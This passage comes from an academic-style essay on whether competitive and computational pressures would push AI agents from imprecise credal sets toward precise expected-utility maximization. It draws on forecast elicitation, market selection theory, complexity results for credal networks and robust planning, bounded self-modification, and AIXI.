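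The ban on widening also depends on forcing the agent to guess. Suppose it can decline, and false guesses carry a penalty. Asked whether snow in New York is more likely in July or in September, it may decline because both are so improbable. Its guesses then no longer reveal all its credences, and it has no accuracy-based reason to prefer its exact credence in July snow to some other very low one. Builes and colleagues exclude abstention for this reason. But AI agents can often decline to act or ask for help, so the case for never widening may be weaker in practice than in the forced-choice test.

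### What an imprecise agent would forecast

Schervish and colleagues presented their elicitation results at a 2025 conference on imprecise probabilities. They use an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule, ask an imprecise agent for a single number rather than a set, and work out which numbers each decision rule would allow the agent to give.

| Decision rule | Forecasts it allows | If the credal set contains only 1/4 and 3/4 |
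|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | Exactly the probabilities in the set | 1/4 or 3/4 |
| Maximality | Everything from the lowest to the highest | Anything from 1/4 to 3/4 |
| Gamma-maximin, under the Brier score | 0.5, or the nearest number in the range | 1/2 |

The Gamma-maximin agent gives one precise forecast. If its range of credences includes 0.5, it forecasts 0.5, because the penalty is then exactly 0.25 whatever happens, and that is the best guarantee available. If its credence in rain runs from 0.2 to 0.4, it forecasts 0.4. The forecast depends on the scoring rule as well as on the agent's beliefs. Under another strictly proper rule that Schervish and colleagues describe, the safe forecast is about 0.577 instead of 0.5. Someone who saw only the agent's forecasts under one rule could easily mistake it for a precise agent, and would learn little about its credal set. An agent using E-admissibility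 would reveal its set, but only if it listed every forecast it was willing to give.

Schervish and colleagues also show why averaging can be a poor way to make imprecise credences precise. Suppose one expert gives events A and B probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, another gives them 0.6 and 0.8, and both consider the events independent. Averaging the experts' probability functions gives A a probability of 0.5, which rises to 0.56 if B happens. An agent that replaced the two functions with their average would treat B as evidence for A, even though neither expert does.

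In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) look for a payment rule that would make a forecaster report its whole credal set honestly. If the forecaster has only its own beliefs to go on, they get a strong form of the old impossibility result. Honesty is never worse than misreporting only if the rule pays the same for every report. They attribute this to the forecaster's incomplete preferences, which leave it unable to rank many of its possible reports.

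In their solution, the person who will use the forecast tells the forecaster in advance how she will combine the probabilities in its report, and pays it a share of what she gains by acting on them. Honesty is then as good for the forecaster as any other policy, but other policies can be equally good. If she always averages the two ends of the range, a forecaster whose credence runs from 0.2 to 0.4 can report just 0.3, and she will act the same way and pay the same amount.

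She can prevent this by choosing the weights at random after she receives the report. If she puts three quarters of the weight on the lower end, an honest report leads her to act on 0.25. The forecaster, using the same weights, now judges her action by that probability too. A report of 0.3 would lead her to act on 0.3 whatever the weights. Singh and colleagues prove that honesty is then the forecaster's single best policy, provided every weighting is possible and her best action varies enough with the probability to distinguish different reports.

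So a suitable payment can reward a forecaster for keeping an imprecise credence, but only because every decision maximizes expected utility under a single probability function once the weights are drawn. Such rewards would preserve the credal set in the forecaster's memory while making the resulting actions precise.

### What log loss rewards

Developers train language models mostly by having them predict the next piece of a text. The penalty is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. This is the logarithmic scoring rule, which is strictly proper. If a certain word follows a certain passage 70% of the time, a prediction of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.693 for a prediction of 0.5. The difference of 0.082 is the relative entropy between the true frequencies and the prediction of 0.5. Economists also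 use relative entropy to measure traders' errors.

Training of this kind is a form of outside selection, and it favours one predictive distribution per passage because the loss is defined only for a single distribution. A system that contains several predictors has to combine them before anyone can score it. Averaging works well because the loss of the average prediction is never higher than the average of the predictors' losses. In the same example, predictors that assign 0.5 and 0.9 have losses of 0.693 and 0.765, while their average, 0.7, has a loss of 0.611.

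But log loss measures the accuracy of predictions and doesn't determine how a system should act when its predictors give different probabilities. Suppose two predictors give a plan a 0.5 and a 0.9 chance of success, and the plan is worth 1 if it succeeds and −2 if it fails. Its expected utility is −0.5 using the first predictor's probability, 0.7 using the second's and 0.1 using their average. A system that acts on the average will go ahead, and one that uses Gamma-maximin will decline. If both systems report the average when they make predictions, they have the same log loss.

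The choice matters most in situations unlike the training data, where predictors with equally good records can disagree widely. Singh and colleagues point out that standard training assumes new cases will resemble the old ones. When new cases might differ, someone has to decide whether the system should do well on average or in the worst case. They describe a 2024 algorithm that trains a portfolio of predictors and leaves this decision to the user.

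## Do markets eliminate ambiguity-averse traders?

An agent that sees no reason to give up its credal set might still lose out to rivals without one. Omohundro expected competition to correct at least the flaws that rivals exploit. The market selection hypothesis in economics is an older and more exact version of this idea. It holds that traders with inaccurate beliefs lose their money to traders with accurate ones, until only the accurate traders affect prices.

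In the 1950s Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman made this argument about firms, and in the 1960s Paul Cootner and Eugene Fama extended it to investors. Blume and Easley (2007) explain in *Market Competition and Selection* that economists used it to defend models in which everyone is rational, because even though real firms might not maximize profits, the survivors would look as if they did. Alchian was more careful, and pointed out that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, however bad they are. Competition also can't favour a way of deciding that nobody uses.

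### How money moves towards accurate beliefs

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) illustrates the hypothesis with a simple economy. In each period either A or B happens. Traders can buy tickets that pay one unit if A happens and tickets that pay one unit if B happens. They have logarithmic utility, so doubling their wealth always adds the same amount of utility. They therefore consume a fixed fraction of their wealth each period and divide the rest between the two tickets in proportion to the probabilities they assign to A and B. Ignoring discounting, the price of an A ticket is then the average of the traders' probabilities for A, weighted by their wealth.

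Suppose the true chance of A is 0.6. One trader believes this, another acts on a probability of 0.5, and both are equally patient. Whenever A happens, the first trader's wealth relative to the second's grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Whenever B happens, it shrinks by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The average change in its logarithm is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5}=0.0201$$

This is the relative entropy between the truth and the second trader's probability. If the two start with equal wealth and A happens in 300 of 500 periods, the first trader ends up about 23,600 times as rich as the second. Luck can delay this result, but the second trader is ahead after 500 periods only if A has happened at most 275 times, which has a probability of just over 1%.

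A third trader firmly believes that the chance of A is 0.8. This belief has a relative entropy of 0.1046, so the third trader falls behind about five times as fast as the trader who acts on 0.5. The trader who acts on 0.5 would drive the third trader out of the market too, and would be about 4,700 times as rich after 100 periods in which A happened 60 times.

The trader who acts on 0.5 doesn't need a precise credence. Suppose a Gamma-maximin trader's credence in A runs from 0.2 to 0.5 and, for simplicity, that it judges each purchase by the expected logarithm of its wealth in the next period. If A tickets cost more than 0.5, it prefers to hold more B tickets than A tickets. The worst case for that holding is the highest probability of A in its range, 0.5, so it divides its money exactly as a precise trader with a credence of 0.5 would. It therefore loses to the trader whose credence is 0.6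 and drives out the one whose credence is 0.8.

If its credence ran from 0.5 to 0.7 instead, it would do even better. Trading with an accurate trader, whose credence is 0.6, it would face a price of 0.6 for A tickets and 0.4 for B tickets, and it would buy equal numbers of each. It would therefore spend 60% of its money on A tickets, as the accurate trader does, so neither would gain on the other. Selection in this economy depends on how close a trader's purchases are to those an accurate trader would make, and an imprecise trader can come closer than a precise one.

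The traders in this example never learn, but wealth moves between them just as probability moves between hypotheses under Bayes' rule. The market price therefore behaves like the forecast of a Bayesian who started with one hypothesis per trader, and in the long run it is only as accurate as the best trader's belief. Selection can even make the price less accurate. If one trader believes 0.5 and another 0.7, the average of their beliefs, 0.6, is exactly right. But the second trader's belief has a slightly higher relative entropy (0.0226), so that trader's share of wealth eventually shrinks to nothing and the price settles at 0.5. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* (Dindo and Massari) makes the general point that selecting the most accurate agent loses whatever the market could have gained by balancing opposite biases.

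### Patience, accuracy and the assumptions

Logarithmic utility makes the example easy to calculate, but the main theorem doesn't depend on it. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that beliefs and patience decide who survives. When the same random process repeats every period, the result takes a simple form. Each trader has a survival index

$$s_i=\ln\beta_i-I(\rho\,\|\,\rho_i)$$

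where $\beta_i$ is the trader's discount factor (the weight it gives to utility next period relative to utility now) and $I(\rho\,\|\,\rho_i)$ is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and its own. A trader vanishes, meaning that its consumption falls to zero in the long run, if anyone else has a higher index.

Patience can make up for some inaccuracy. If the trader who believes 0.6 has a discount factor of 0.95, its index is −0.0513. A trader who acts on 0.5 but has a discount factor of 0.97 has a higher index, −0.0506, and will eventually own everything. Patience isn't enough for the trader who believes 0.8, because its index stays below −0.1046 even if it is almost perfectly patient.

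The theorem assumes that markets are complete, so that traders can buy and sell claims on every possible event, and that total output stays between fixed limits. It also assumes that there are finitely many traders, all of whom maximize expected utility, dislike risk, would give up almost anything to avoid consuming nothing, and assign positive probability to everything that can happen. In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni proved a similar result, that when traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive.

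Blume and Easley's 1992 model is less favourable to expected-utility maximizers. It compares fixed rules for saving and investing, and the winning rule is the one that makes a trader's share of total wealth grow fastest on average. If traders save at the same rate, the best rule is to divide money according to the true probabilities, as a trader with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs would. But an expected-utility maximizer with correct beliefs and a different attitude to risk can lose to traders whose rules no rational trader would use. Attitudes to risk don't affect which traders survive under the stronger assumptions of the 2006 theorem, which include letting traders choose how much to save.

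Some of these results favour Bayesian learning. According to Blume and Easley's 2007 survey, markets select Bayesians who give some probability to the true process over comparable non-Bayesians. Among such Bayesians, markets select those with fewer unknown quantities to learn. But the 2006 theorem compares expected-utility maximizers only with one another, so economists had to add imprecise or ambiguity-averse traders to the model to find out how they would do.

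### Traders who dislike ambiguity

Scott Condie first studied this question in *Living with ambiguity* (2008). He modeled a market in which traders who follow Gamma-maximin, which economists call max-min expected utility, trade with expected-utility maximizers who have correct beliefs. As Beker summarizes the result in *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity* (2016), the ambiguity-averse traders survive only if the true distribution lies in the interior of their credal set and they are fully insured, so that their wealth doesn't depend on what happens. When they do survive, they have no lasting effect on prices.

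The Gamma-maximin trader with a credence between 0.5 and 0.7 met both conditions because total output was constant. When output varies, somebody has to bear what economists call aggregate risk. Suppose the economy produces 12 units if A happens and 8 if B happens, and an accurate trader with logarithmic utility owns nearly all of it. That trader spends 60% of its money on A tickets and must hold about 12 of them for every 8 B tickets, so the two tickets must cost the same. At equal prices the Gamma-maximin trader buys the same number of each, just as a precise trader with a credence of 0.5 would. It is in effect paying the accurate trader for insurance, and it therefore loses ground at 0.0201 per period even though its credal set contains the truth.

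Condie's comparison isn't quite fair to ambiguity aversion, as Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012) point out in *Survival with Ambiguity*. His expected-utility maximizers know the true distribution and his ambiguity-averse traders don't, so either their attitude or their ignorance might cause their ruin. Gamma-maximin is also an extreme form of caution. Guerdjikova and Sciubba therefore give all traders the same correct beliefs and the same discount factor, and vary only their attitude to ambiguity.

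Their traders face several possible distributions, numbered *n*, and have a single probability $\mu_n$ for each. A trader values an uncertain future at

$$\phi^{-1}\Big(\sum_n \mu_n\,\phi(E_n[U])\Big)$$

Here $E_n[U]$ is expected utility under distribution *n*, and $\phi$ is an increasing function. If $\phi$ is a straight line, the trader maximizes expected utility. If $\phi$ bends downwards, distributions with low expected utility count for more. These traders have precise beliefs about which distribution is true, so their caution comes entirely from $\phi$.

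Suppose two distributions are equally likely and give expected utilities of 4 and 16. An expected-utility maximizer values this prospect at 10. If $\phi$ is the square root, the ambiguity-averse trader averages 2 and 4 and squares the result, which gives 9. Guerdijkova and Sciubba show that such a trader behaves like an expected-utility maximizer with different beliefs and a different discount factor. In this case it acts as if the worse distribution had a probability of 2/3 and its own discount factor were 1.125 times as high. The distorted beliefs lower its survival index for that period by at most 0.059, while the extra saving from the higher discount factor raises it by 0.118.

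Whether the extra saving makes up for the distorted beliefs depends on the shape of $\phi$. Under constant absolute ambiguity aversion, the effective discount factor doesn't change, so the trader has distorted beliefs and no extra saving to offset them. Under the kinds of increasing aversion studied in the paper, it also saves less. When $\phi$ is the square root, aversion to ambiguity falls as the trader gets richer. The trader then saves especially hard when it is poor, which keeps its consumption from shrinking to zero.

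The 2012 version of the paper showed that traders of this last kind survive with positive probability. The journal version, *Survival with ambiguity* (Guerdijkova and Sciubba, 2014), shows that they survive with probability one if their motive to save against ambiguity is strong enough, a condition that the square root satisfies. If there is also aggregate risk, these traders drive out expected-utility maximizers with correct beliefs.

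| Ambiguity-averse trader | Does total output vary? | Can traders learn the true distribution? | Result against accurate expected-utility maximizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin (Condie) | No | Not necessarily | Can survive if fully insured, with no lasting effect on prices |
| Gamma-maximin (Condie) | Yes, persistently | Not necessarily | Vanishes |
| Smooth (Guerdijkova and Sciubba) | Either | Yes | Survives, with no lasting effect on prices |
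| Smooth, any attitude | No | No | Survives, with no lasting effect on prices |
| Smooth, constant or increasing aversion | Yes | No | Vanishes |
| Smooth, decreasing aversion and a strong motive to save | Yes | No | Survives and drives out the others |

The last row is a counterexample to the claim that markets always eliminate ambiguity-averse traders. The extra saving helps the trader, so the result doesn't show that ambiguity aversion is an advantage in itself. An expected-utility maximizer with accurate beliefs and enough additional patience should do at least as well, since it would save as much without distorting its beliefs. Condie's result has a similar limit, because the Gamma-maximin trader loses by acting on the wrong probability, and a precise trader who acted on that probability would lose just as fast.

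In some markets, ambiguity-averse traders may invest just as expected-utility maximizers do. An ambiguity-averse trader who sees the current price may neither buy nor sell over a wide range of prices, like the agent that would buy the horse-race ticket only below 20 cents and sell it only above 40. No expected-utility maximizer does that, as James Dow and Sérgio Werlang pointed out in 1992. But many markets use limit orders, in which traders state in advance the prices at which they will buy or sell. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) proves that an ambiguity-averse trader's investments in such a market always match those of some expected-utility maximizer. Selection that depends only on investments would then favor neither trader over the other.

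### Markets in which inaccurate traders persist

When markets are incomplete, meaning that traders can't buy claims on every event, accurate beliefs may not be enough for a trader to survive. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, some traders are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Traders with accurate beliefs see that saving at this price is a poor deal, so they consume more now. That is the right decision by their own standards, but the optimists keep saving and eventually own everything. Coury and Sciubba show that, whatever the traders' discount factors, incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, some of which never approach the truth. Other models have no final winner. Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay found cases in which each trader's consumption repeatedly comes close to zero.

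The standard theorem also assumes that a trader adds up its utility period by period. Under recursive preferences, a trader combines today's consumption with the value of its future, so its attitude to risk can differ from its willingness to postpone consumption. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari 2019) lists work by Jaroslav Borovička and Pietro Dindo on such preferences among the cases where the market selection hypothesis fails. Guerdijkova and Sciubba's ambiguity-averse traders also have recursive preferences, so their attitude to ambiguity can change how much they save.

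Massari's own example has complete markets and traders who all maximize ordinary expected utility. An urn starts with one red and one white ball, and after each draw the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see what is in the urn before every draw. Each unskilled trader always assigns red the same probability, and there is a continuum of these traders, whose beliefs cover every value between 0 and 1. The share of red draws eventually settles at a random value, and the unskilled traders whose beliefs happen to match it grow rich. If traders are only mildly averse to risk, each unskilled trader expects high returns and saves a lot, and the skilled traders vanish as a group. The survivors have precise beliefs but succeed by luck, and prices still end up reflecting the correct probabilities.

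### What if all of an agent's models are wrong?

In most of these comparisons, at least one trader has correct beliefs, but an agent in a complicated environment may have no correct model. It can then lose money indefinitely even if no competitor exploits it.

Suppose again that the true chance of A is 0.6, but an agent considers only two models, in which the chance is 0.5 or 0.8. It has a precise prior over them and updates by Bayes' rule. After enough observations it becomes nearly certain of 0.5, which has the lower relative entropy. Someone then offers to sell it a ticket every period for 45 cents. The ticket pays a dollar if A doesn't happen. The agent expects to gain 5 cents each time, so it buys. The ticket is worth only 40 cents, so the agent loses 5 cents per period on average for as long as the offer lasts, when it could have guaranteed itself zero by declining.

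Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* uses this kind of failure to compare decision rules. The first test, safety, requires the agent's long-run average payoff to be at least about as high as the best payoff it could guarantee whatever happened. Expected-utility maximizers who ignore the possibility that all their models are wrong fail this test in many decision problems. When one of the agent's models is right or nearly right, the second test requires the agent to do about as well as an ordinary Bayesian with a correct model, who may also explore too little.

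An agent that always prepares for the worst of its models fails the second test. If the true chance of A were 0.5, a Gamma-maximin agent that never dropped the 0.8 model would value the ticket at 20 cents and forgo an average gain of 5 cents per period forever. Using a credal set doesn't guarantee against losses either. If the true chance were 0.3, outside the agent's range, it would buy tickets on A at 45 cents and lose an average of 15 cents on each.

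Lanzani's solution is to make caution depend on how well the models have explained the past. The agent values an action *a* at

$$\sum_q \mu(q)\,\min_p\Big(E_p[u(a)]+\frac{1}{\lambda}R(p\,\|\,q)\Big)$$

For each model *q*, the agent looks for a nearby distribution *p* under which the action does badly, with a penalty for distance measured by the relative entropy *R*. It then averages over the models using its prior or updated probabilities $\mu$. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, this is ordinary expected utility. As $\lambda$ grows, the agent considers worse distributions.

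Lanzani sets $\lambda$ in proportion to the average log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a less restricted set of distributions fits the data than the agent's own models do. In the ticket example, this average settles at 0.0201 per period. If the agent sets $\lambda$ by dividing the average by a constant smaller than about 0.05, it becomes cautious enough to stop buying. If the true chance were 0.5, the average would fall towards zero and the agent would keep buying at a profit. Lanzani proves that a rule of this form, with a suitable constant, passes both tests in any decision problem he considers. If caution grows much faster or much more slowly than the average, the agent fails at least one test in some problems.

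An agent that follows this rule needn't become an expected-utility maximizer. Its caution disappears only if one of its models fits. Otherwise, it may settle on a moderate level of caution or move in cycles. In a cycle, a safe action produces results that the agent's models explain well, so it becomes less cautious and tries a riskier action. Its models explain the results of that action badly, so it becomes cautious again.

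This gives a self-improving agent its own reason to change in the opposite direction from the one Omohundro predicted, since it can compare its forecasts with its records and notice that it keeps losing money it expected to make. But the argument is against trusting a short list of models, not against precise probabilities as such. A Bayesian whose prior covered every possible chance of A would soon learn that the chance was about 0.6 and stop buying the ticket. The case for Lanzani's rule is strongest where no agent could write down a prior that includes the truth.

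### How far does the comparison with AI systems go?

The market theorems apply most directly to AI systems that trade with their own budgets and reinvest what they earn. Similar mathematics would apply if people copied AI systems in proportion to their returns and all copies faced the same risks. Norman shows that with logarithmic utility and a Markov assumption (what happens next depends only on the present state), traders' shares of consumption follow the replicator dynamics, the standard equation in evolutionary game theory for types that multiply according to their success.

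A small change in how people copy the systems can change which ones win. Suppose A tickets cost 0.55 and B tickets 0.45, and the true chance of A is still 0.6. A system that puts all its money on A earns 9% per period on average, while one that splits its money 60 to 40 between A and B earns 1%. A trader that always bet everything on A would soon lose everything. But if a company runs thousands of copies of each system on independent bets, pools each system's returns and funds new copies in proportion to those totals, the system that bets everything on A takes over, even though it acts as if A were certain. The link between survival and accurate probabilities depends on each trader's wealth compounding through a single sequence of events.

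Investors and customers also decide which systems continue, so research on firms is a better guide here than research on traders. Blume and Easley note in their 2007 survey that a firm can survive with a poor decision rule if its investors wrongly believe in it, though its survival then depends on theirs. They also describe Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's result that a firm maximizing the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. Different rules would make its survival most likely. Developers can also select systems by their test scores, with no market involved.

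The assumptions about the economy may fail too. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, warn that market selection can fail when consumption grows too quickly. Consumption could easily grow that quickly in an economy that AI transforms. There are also no markets for claims on most of the events that AI systems make decisions about.

Even where the theorems hold, selection against small errors is slow. A trader who acts on a probability of 0.59 when the true probability is 0.6 takes about 3,300 periods to lose half its initial relative wealth. An automated trader might make that many independent bets in a short time, but a system that makes a few large decisions would probably be obsolete first. Such competition should therefore remove AI systems that repeatedly act on badly wrong probabilities, including very pessimistic ones. There is much less reason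 to expect it to remove a credal set that rarely changes what the system does.

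## Does limited computing power favour precise credences?

Omohundro said that a self-improving agent would repair a flaw only if the repair did not take too many resources, and Bales listed the computation needed for exact maximization as one of its drawbacks. How much this matters depends on how much computation precise maximization needs, and on whether deciding with a credal set needs more or less.

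### The cost of exact maximization

*Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) uses the example of packing a backpack. An agent wants the most valuable load it can make from ten items with different values and weights, and the backpack holds 265 units of weight. A computer can check all 1,024 subsets of ten items almost instantly, but each extra item doubles the number of subsets, so 30 items have more than a billion and 100 items have about 10³⁰. Shortcuts can miss the best load. For example, packing the items with the most value per unit of weight first produces a load worth 322, while the best load is worth 375.

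This problem is NP-hard. If a method could solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of items, similar methods would exist for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. People struggle with these problems too. In an experiment that Bossaerts and colleagues describe, about 77% of participants solved the easiest backpack problems, but only about 7% solved the hardest.

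An expected-utility maximizer also has to work out probabilities, which the backpack problem leaves out. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways. A Bayesian network reduces the storage needed by linking each variable only to the few others it directly depends on. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact updating in such networks is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation with guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard in general.

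### Is it cheaper to behave as if one maximized?

Omohundro predicted only that the agent would behave *as if* it maximized expected utility, and behaving that way might seem to take less computing power than calculating expected utilities. The cognitive scientists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford defended rational models of the mind this way, pointing out that birds fly without knowing aerodynamics.

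Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, reject this defence. NP-hardness is a property of the required match between inputs and outputs, so it applies to any procedure that always produces the right outputs, including an unconscious one or a neural network. Evolution or training could store some answers in advance, but not for an unlimited range of new situations. An agent could also use rules of thumb, but wherever their answers differ from a maximizer's, it isn't behaving as if it maximized. Bossaerts and colleagues also argue that an agent whose choices always match a maximizer's has somehow solved the maximizer's problem.

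The better reply is that agents don't face every possible problem. Van Rooij and colleagues suggest that a problem may become tractable when restricted to the cases an agent normally meets. A designer can also use a coarser model. According to *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018), updating is efficient in polytrees, which are networks with at most one path between any two variables.

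An agent can therefore act like an exact maximizer in familiar situations with a reasonable amount of computation. This fits Omohundro's more careful claim that a powerful system would approximate the best behaviour its resources allow. But outside those situations, its choices must differ from a maximizer's in infinitely many cases, so we can't assume it will be coherent in situations its designers did not anticipate.

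None of this is a reason to prefer a credal set, because an agent that lacks the computing power for exact calculations with one probability function will usually find them even harder with many.

### Why credal sets usually cost more

A credal network is a Bayesian network with sets of probabilities in place of single ones. Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013), in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*, give an example that we can restate with two coins. Each coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.5, and the agent wants the lowest probability that the two coins match. If the coins are independent whatever their exact chances of heads, the agent needs to check only the four combinations of end points. These give 0.52, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the lowest probability is 0.5.

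Bayesian inference adds up probabilities over many cases. Credal inference also requires a search for the probabilities that make the total as low or as high as possible, and the best choice for this in one part of the network can depend on choices elsewhere. Thirty variables with two end points each would have more than a billion combinations.

How much computation is needed also depends on how independence is defined. Mauá and colleagues compare strong independence, used in the coin example, with epistemic irrelevance, which requires only that learning about one variable leaves the range of probabilities for the other unchanged. Epistemic irrelevance allows more probability functions, so the lowest probability that the coins match falls to 5/11, but it makes the calculation easier in some networks.

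| Network | Bayesian | Credal, strong independence | Credal, epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of hidden states, predicting the latest from earlier observations | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient |
| Tree | Efficient | NP-hard | Efficient |
| Polytree | Efficient | NP-hard, but efficient if all variables are binary | NP-hard |
| General network | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-hard |

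Cozman and Mauá compare the general cases under strong independence in *On the Complexity of Propositional and Relational Credal Networks*. The complexity class PP includes deciding whether a probability exceeds some threshold. A problem in NP^PP can require a search in which checking each candidate means solving a problem in PP.

These results describe the worst cases, and designers can avoid some of them. Mauá and colleagues cite an efficient approximation method for credal networks that are close enough to trees and whose variables have few possible values. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) shows that, for yes-or-no variables, inference is essentially no harder than in a Bayesian network of the same shape if the parts of the network that contain loops have precise probabilities and the parts together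 form a polytree. A designer could therefore keep imprecise probabilities only where evidence is limited. A credal set can also be a short list of complete models, in which case calculating a probability under five models takes about five times as much computation as under one.

### Planning for the worst case

Choosing a plan can be harder than calculating a probability. The standard model for planning over time is a Markov decision process, in which the agent's current state and chosen action determine its chances of moving to other states and collecting rewards. When the agent knows these chances, efficient methods find a best policy that depends only on the current state. A robust Markov decision process replaces the known chances with a set of possible chances, and the agent applies Gamma-maximin to whole policies by looking for the one with the best worst case.

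Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that when the set of possible probabilities is arbitrary, finding the worst case for even one fixed policy can be NP-hard. His proof uses the problem of finding a round trip that visits every city exactly once. A traveller earns a reward only in the starting city, and an adversary chooses the chances of taking each road to delay the traveller's returns. The chances of entering each city must add up to one. The adversary can reduce the traveller's total reward to a certain minimum only if such a round trip exists, so anyone who could always calculate the worst case could solve the round-trip problem, which is NP-hard.

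A robust policy may also need memory. One of Grand-Clément's examples can be pictured as two buttons, one that always leads to a reward and one that never does, where the agent doesn't know which is which. An agent without memory can do no better than press at random forever, but one that remembers the result of its first press can choose the right button from then on. A precise agent with a credence of 0.5 that each button is the rewarding one would also need memory. Comparing robust planning with planning under *known* chances therefore exaggerates how much computing power a designer saves by choosing a single prior.

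Robust planning becomes tractable if the set is rectangular, meaning the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others. The agent can then work backwards one state at a time. According to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), it can find an optimal policy in polynomial time if the set is also convex. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, in general, only rectangular sets are compatible with this method.

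Rectangular sets can make an agent too pessimistic. Suppose a route crosses two bridges, and a storm has damaged exactly one. The agent has a 0.9 chance of crossing the sound bridge and a 0.5 chance of crossing the damaged one, so its chance of completing the route is 0.45. A rectangular set would also include the case where both are damaged, so the worst-case chance would fall to 0.25.

The same simplification affects the money pump about life on another planet, in which hearing the news would dilate the agent's credence in heads from 0.5 to the range from 0.2 to 0.8. If the set is rectangular with respect to that news, that range already applies before the agent hears it. A bet on heads is then worth no more to the agent than a bet on life, so the agent has no reason to pay to avoid the news. It saves computation and escapes the money pump without adopting precise credences, but it no longer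 prefers to bet on the fair coin.

Limited computing power may still lead a designer to choose a single probability function, and an agent short of computing power might switch to one itself. Neither choice would show that imprecision is irrational. The program that needs the least computation might not maximize expected utility under any probability function, since shortcuts can make choices inconsistent. Methods that use credal sets also become more practical as computing power grows. The pressure towards precision may therefore be strongest in agents with little computing power, whereas Omohundro expected agents to become more rational as their resources grew.

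### What if the agent makes mistakes when it modifies itself?

Omohundro's argument also depends on the agent being good at repairing itself. Tom Everitt and co-authors proved in 2016 that being able to self-modify does not harm a perfectly rational agent that judges each change by its current goals. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study imperfect agents. At each step, their agent chooses both an action and the policy that will choose its next action. It earns between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step and discounts future utility by a factor γ per step.

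They consider four kinds of imperfection:

- An imperfect optimizer sometimes chooses options that are slightly worse than the best.
- A misaligned agent has a slightly wrong utility function.
- An ignorant agent has slightly wrong probabilities.
- An impatient agent discounts the future too heavily.

Only the imperfect optimizer can do worse because it is able to modify itself. If its initial policy is within ε of the best possible expected utility, its expected loss from step *t* onwards, measured from that step, can be as high as about

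$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, so the most the agent could earn is 10. It might behave perfectly for 44 steps and then adopt a policy that earns nothing from then on. Judged from the start, this plan loses only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, because the loss is far in the future, and that is within the agent's margin of error. But by step 45, the agent is losing everything it could still have earned. Without self-modification, an agent that stays within the same margin at every step never loses more than 0.1 from any point onwards.

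The other three agents can also lose utility, but self-modification doesn't make their worst case worse. With γ at 0.9, an agent whose probabilities are off by 0.01 could lose up to about 1.65 of a possible 10 units of utility. But because this agent optimizes perfectly according to its own beliefs, it never adopts a policy it considers worse, and its losses don't grow over time.

Tětek and colleagues analyse worst cases, so their result doesn't show that imperfect optimizers usually deteriorate. They also assume that nobody can correct the agent and that it can rewrite itself without limit. All four kinds of agent have a single probability function, so the result doesn't show whether precise or imprecise agents modify themselves more safely. It does weaken Omohundro's inference that an agent that looks for its flaws will end up with none. An agent too limited to maximize exactly may also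 make mistakes when it repairs itself, and heavy discounting can lead it to overlook the long-term damage. Tětek and colleagues note that designers might introduce discounting because planning for the distant future takes too much computation.

### How imprecision can appear in an idealized Bayesian

Even unlimited computing time might not give an agent a complete probability function. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every environment a computer program could simulate, gives shorter programs more weight, and maximizes its expected total reward. Some of these programs stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify and remove all of them. As a result, AIXI's probabilities for what happens next may add up to less than one.

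For example, suppose there are only two programs, each with a weight of 0.5. The first assigns probability 0.8 to a green light and 0.2 to a red light. The second runs forever without predicting anything. Together they give green a probability of 0.4 and red 0.1, which leaves 0.5 unassigned.

Researchers have usually interpreted the missing 0.5 as the agent's chance of dying. Another approach is to ignore the silent program and rescale the other probabilities to 0.8 for green and 0.2 for red. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proposes treating the missing 0.5 as total ignorance. Any part of it could then belong to green and the rest to red, so the agent has a credal set in which the probability of green ranges from 0.4 to 0.9.

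They evaluate actions with the Choquet integral, a form of averaging that works when probabilities don't add up to one. Here it equals the lowest expected utility over the credal set, so the agent follows Gamma-maximin. If green is worth 10 and red is worth 2, the lowest expected utility comes from giving all the missing probability to red, which yields 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one would give 8.4, and treating the missing probability as death with a utility of 0 would give 4.2.

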